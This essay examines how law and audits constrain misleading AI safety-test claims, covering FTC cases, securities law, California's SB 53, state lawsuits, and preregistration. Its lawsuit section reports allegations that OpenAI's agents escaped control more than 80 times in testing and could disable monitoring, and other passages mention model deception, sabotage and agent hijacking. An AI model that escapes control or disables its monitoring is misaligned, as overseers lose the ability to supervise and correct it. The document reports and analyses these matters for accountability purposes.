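A developer that makes up a good safety score can be sued by regulators, customers, competitors and shareholders. But most claims in launch posts come from real tests, and any that mislead do so by leaving something out. Omissions are much harder to punish, so some governments and researchers also want outside audits and stricter rules for testing.

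### When a claim about a test breaks the law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an advertising claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and would matter to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so advertising a guessed score breaks the rule even if a later test confirms the number.

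Specific claims are the easiest to challenge. For example, a regulator could use adversarial prompts to check xAI's claim that Grok 4.1 refuses almost all harmful requests. Boasts such as "the world's best" usually count as puffery, praise so vague that courts assume no reasonable buyer relies on it.

The FTC applied these rules to a test score in April 2025. Workado had advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing on general-purpose text found 53% accuracy, the National Law Review reports. Workado had said it developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing. The FTC's final order bars Workado from claiming that such a product works unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim, and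 requires it to keep that evidence.

A safety score can mislead if a company measures it in one set-up and advertises it for every set-up. Regulators have not settled how much evidence a claim about AI performance needs. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's briefing, predicts that companies will have to show how they trained and tested the model.

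Texas settled a similar case in 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarised patients' conditions for staff at four or more large hospitals. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which the Texas Attorney General found was probably inaccurate. According to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, Pieces paid nothing but accepted requirements for its future marketing. Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG* reports that the company said the state's press release "dangerously misrepresents" the agreement. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the figures were wrong.

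Proving a very low error rate requires checking many outputs. If a tester checks n summaries and finds no severe errors, the highest severe error rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is about 3 ÷ n. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe errors. It had generated more than 5.4 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, so it had enough, but at two minutes each, checking 300,000 would take 10,000 hours.

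Competitors can also sue under the federal Lanham Act. When Anthropic published a chart in which Google's and OpenAI's models were easier to hijack than its own, both companies could have rerun the tests on their own models and sued if the chart was false. But they publish comparisons too, which gives them a reason not to sue.

### Misstatements to investors

Investors have the strongest grounds to sue over statements in a filing such as Anthropic's S-1. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue over a false statement that would matter to an investor, or over an omission that makes the document misleading. They don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them, but for other statements they must show that it lied or was reckless.

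Now that the public can buy Anthropic's shares, a false score in one of its launch posts could harm shareholders as well as customers. But to recover damages, shareholders would have to show that the price fell because the false score was exposed, and a corrected jailbreak rate would rarely move a $2 trillion company's share price by more than its usual daily change.

In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a registration statement, the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about its basis that investors would expect to know. Putting "we suspect" in front of "the best-aligned frontier model" therefore wouldn't protect a company that had no comparison with rival models. Anthropic had one and described it in its system card.

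In *Macquarie* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main rule against securities fraud, though a half-truth can. A company that publishes nothing about agent hijacking therefore faces less risk of liability under that rule than one that publishes only its best result.

### California's law on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. Frontier developers are those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

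The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaped control. Most safety claims in launch posts fall outside this definition, including those about sycophancy, invented facts and ordinary agent hijacking, but a claim that a model is below a capability threshold for biological weapons falls inside it.

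SB 53 also limits selective reporting of tests for the most serious risks. With each new model, a large developer must summarise the risk assessments required under its framework, their results, and how much third parties were involved. The developer can include this summary in a system card, and because it writes the summary itself, it can still choose what to emphasise.

The penalty looks heavy next to those in ordinary consumer law:

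| Law | Who can seek the penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | The FTC | Usually an order first, then more than $50,000 for each breach of it |
| Florida's deceptive practices law | State lawyers | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | State and local government lawyers | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| California's SB 53 | The Attorney General only | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |

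The total penalty could still be larger under the Unfair Competition Law than under SB 53. If a judge treated each of 100,000 misled customers as a separate violation, the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law would be $250 million, while the maximum for one false statement under SB 53 would be $1 million. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first prominent allegation of a violation of the law, which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made in February 2026 after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project said the company's own framework required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by a model with that rating. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called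 the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its experts' judgement that this model could not, but it acknowledged having no definitive test of that ability.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute shows a weakness in SB 53, which holds companies to promises they write themselves. A vague promise is easier to keep than a precise one, and the only evidence of whether a company kept its promise may come from its own tests.

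A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* raised a different objection, that companies will avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all because any statement might count as misleading. The required summaries limit how much companies can leave out about a new model, and the good-faith exemption protects honest mistakes, but executives can still decline to discuss the subject in interviews.

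The ban also covers exaggerating a risk, not only hiding it. A company that sought attention by knowingly exaggerating a model's ability to attack power stations would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk. Prosecutors are less likely to bring a case over exaggeration, because it seldom has an obvious victim.

### Investigations and lawsuits since mid-2026

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites a person familiar with the inquiry, who said it would look for unfair and deceptive practices. Such practices can include misleading the public about what a product can do.

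In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards and for some of their marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Investigators can use these to compare what a company told customers with what it knew at the time. As of early October, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

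The FTC also planned to request information from METR, according to a CBS report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). That could help the agency check companies' claims against evidence the companies never published. It could also make developers more reluctant to show outside testers anything embarrassing.

States have moved faster. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida sued on 1 June on ten counts, including deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation. On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI separately. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe even though its design endangered children and other vulnerable people. The states want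 court orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). OpenAI answered that no system is perfect and that it had added protections for younger users.

California's own suit, filed on 16 November, concerns what OpenAI said about its testing. The state had been investigating the Hugging Face attack and had served a subpoena in September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused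 to give details of all the incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the legal grounds include public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports. But according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta used OpenAI's disclosures against it, citing its statement that its agents could disable monitoring and its finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. If companies conclude that candid reports mainly help the people suing them, they will publish fewer. Courts could reduce that risk by penalizing companies for misleading assurances rather than for later admissions.

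### What remains legal

Selective reporting is usually legal. A company that runs five tests and advertises only the one its model passed has made a true claim, and a regulator would have to show that customers took the result to mean something more. The FTC can bring such a case because it treats misleading omissions as deceptive, but doing so is difficult because it must first learn that the other four tests exist.

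These laws also don't cover what governments say about test results. The FTC can't sue Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for declaring that "American AI dominates" after a test of one Chinese company's models. Under the Information Quality Act of 2000, people can ask a federal agency to correct information it has published, but courts have mostly declined to review the agency's answer. The First Amendment strongly protects think tanks and newspapers that quote a result without naming the model or its date, so other people have to correct them in public.

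### Who would hire the auditors

An auditor can look for omissions that a court would never hear about. An early draft of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, which would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Late amendments removed the requirement, according to the California Legislature's records.

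Other states have used California's law as a model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act relies mainly on what developers disclose and lets them decide whether to hire an auditor.

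Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. The law puts this duty on developers, so they will presumably hire and pay the auditors, as companies do with accountants. How well the audits restrain advertising will depend on how much of them the public can read. If only the verdict is published, companies will be able to use a pass much like the certificates on their trust pages. In California, a company could also cite a clean audit as evidence that its safety claims were reasonable.

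California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have chosen among these bodies, and certification would have given them a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Because they could also have advertised the certification, they would have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Another California bill, AB 1405, as the Assembly passed it that year, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and let people report their misconduct. It wouldn't have required any audits, but it would have made careless auditors easier to identify.

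The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and their commitments include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Since the companies police themselves, each would presumably choose and pay its own auditor, and the accord gives nobody a legal right to see the findings. Signing is already good publicity, but it could also create some liability. The FTC has long sued companies that broke their published privacy promises, and it could bring the same kind of case against a company that advertised its compliance but did not comply.

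The accord resembles the rules that American companies follow for their accounts. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved misleading accounts. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, and set up a public board to inspect audits. A board committee could similarly keep an AI auditor independent of the managers who want to launch a model, but the accord has no equivalent of the public inspectors.

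Embedded evaluators have closer access than most auditors. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them in September, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Anthropic picked METR, which takes no money from it, and kept the right to redact non-public information. The arrangement gives Anthropic no legal protection, but Anthropic can tell investors and customers that outside evaluators work inside the company. METR doesn't certify that a company has passed, so Anthropic has less to advertise than it would with a certificate.

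All of these schemes need qualified people who don't work for the developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on carrying out SB 53, says California must strengthen its system for evaluating AI. The field is so small that, since working on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives companies' incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

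### Committing to tests in advance

Testers can make selective reporting harder by committing to a list of tests before they see any results, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. There is evidence from medicine that such commitments matter. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large American trials of heart drugs and supplements. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, 2 of 25 found one. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the fall.

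A developer that wants to keep its plan private could publish a cryptographic hash of it, as Anthropic did with unpatched software flaws, and reveal the plan along with the results. It would have to publish only one hash, since a company that posted ten could later reveal whichever plan suited it. Committing in advance doesn't stop a company from choosing tests it expects to win, or from trying them privately first.

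### Keeping the questions secret

Held-out tests, whose questions the developer never sees, prevent training on the answers but not repeated attempts. Suppose a secret test has 400 questions and a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each of which would answer 80% correctly on average. Chance moves each score by about 2 points, and the best of the 20 will typically score almost 84%. If the company publishes that score, it will seem to have improved its model when it hasn't. The organiser can fix this by limiting submissions or publishing their number. Outsiders still have to trust that the secret questions are fair.

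### Reporting every run

Publishing every run shows readers how many results a company had to choose from. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the versions in medical journals. The FDA judged 38 of the trials (51%) to be positive, but 94% of those published in journals looked positive, because most of the others went unpublished or appeared in a more flattering form. The FDA knew about the missing trials only because companies had to register them.

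Each result should also come with its uncertainty. If attackers hijack one model in 30 of 100 attempts and another in 22 of 100, the 8-point gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could easily produce it. At the same rates, testers would need about 230 attempts per model before a 95% interval around the gap excluded zero. A company that had to print the interval would find it hard to advertise the 100-attempt result as evidence that its model is safer.

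In 2025 Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. It includes which version the developer tested, how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities, and how the results led to the safety conclusion. A full report can still describe a badly chosen test, and a company that doesn't want to reveal a dangerous ability can test for it weakly. Reporting the testers' effort makes weak testing easier to notice, but it doesn't replace a second tester with the same access.

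### A guaranteed right to publish

A contract can give an outside tester the right to publish its conclusions even if the developer objects. This stops the developer from suppressing a bad result and removes much of its power to soften the wording. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. AI testers could agree to a similar delay for dangerous findings.

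Some redactions would still be necessary. When a developer redacts its own documents, SB 53 requires it to describe the kind of information it removed, give its reason, and keep the full version for five years. An evaluator's contract could include the same rule. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, but not outside testers, who may have signed non-disclosure agreements.

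A right to publish doesn't help testers if the developer never invites them, or doesn't invite them back. Researchers can buy access to a released model, but companies' terms of service often forbid the attacks that a safety test requires. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test models in good faith. That promise would let critics test a released product without the developer's permission, but it wouldn't give them access to the unreleased versions, or the versions without safeguards, that METR and UK AISI have seen.
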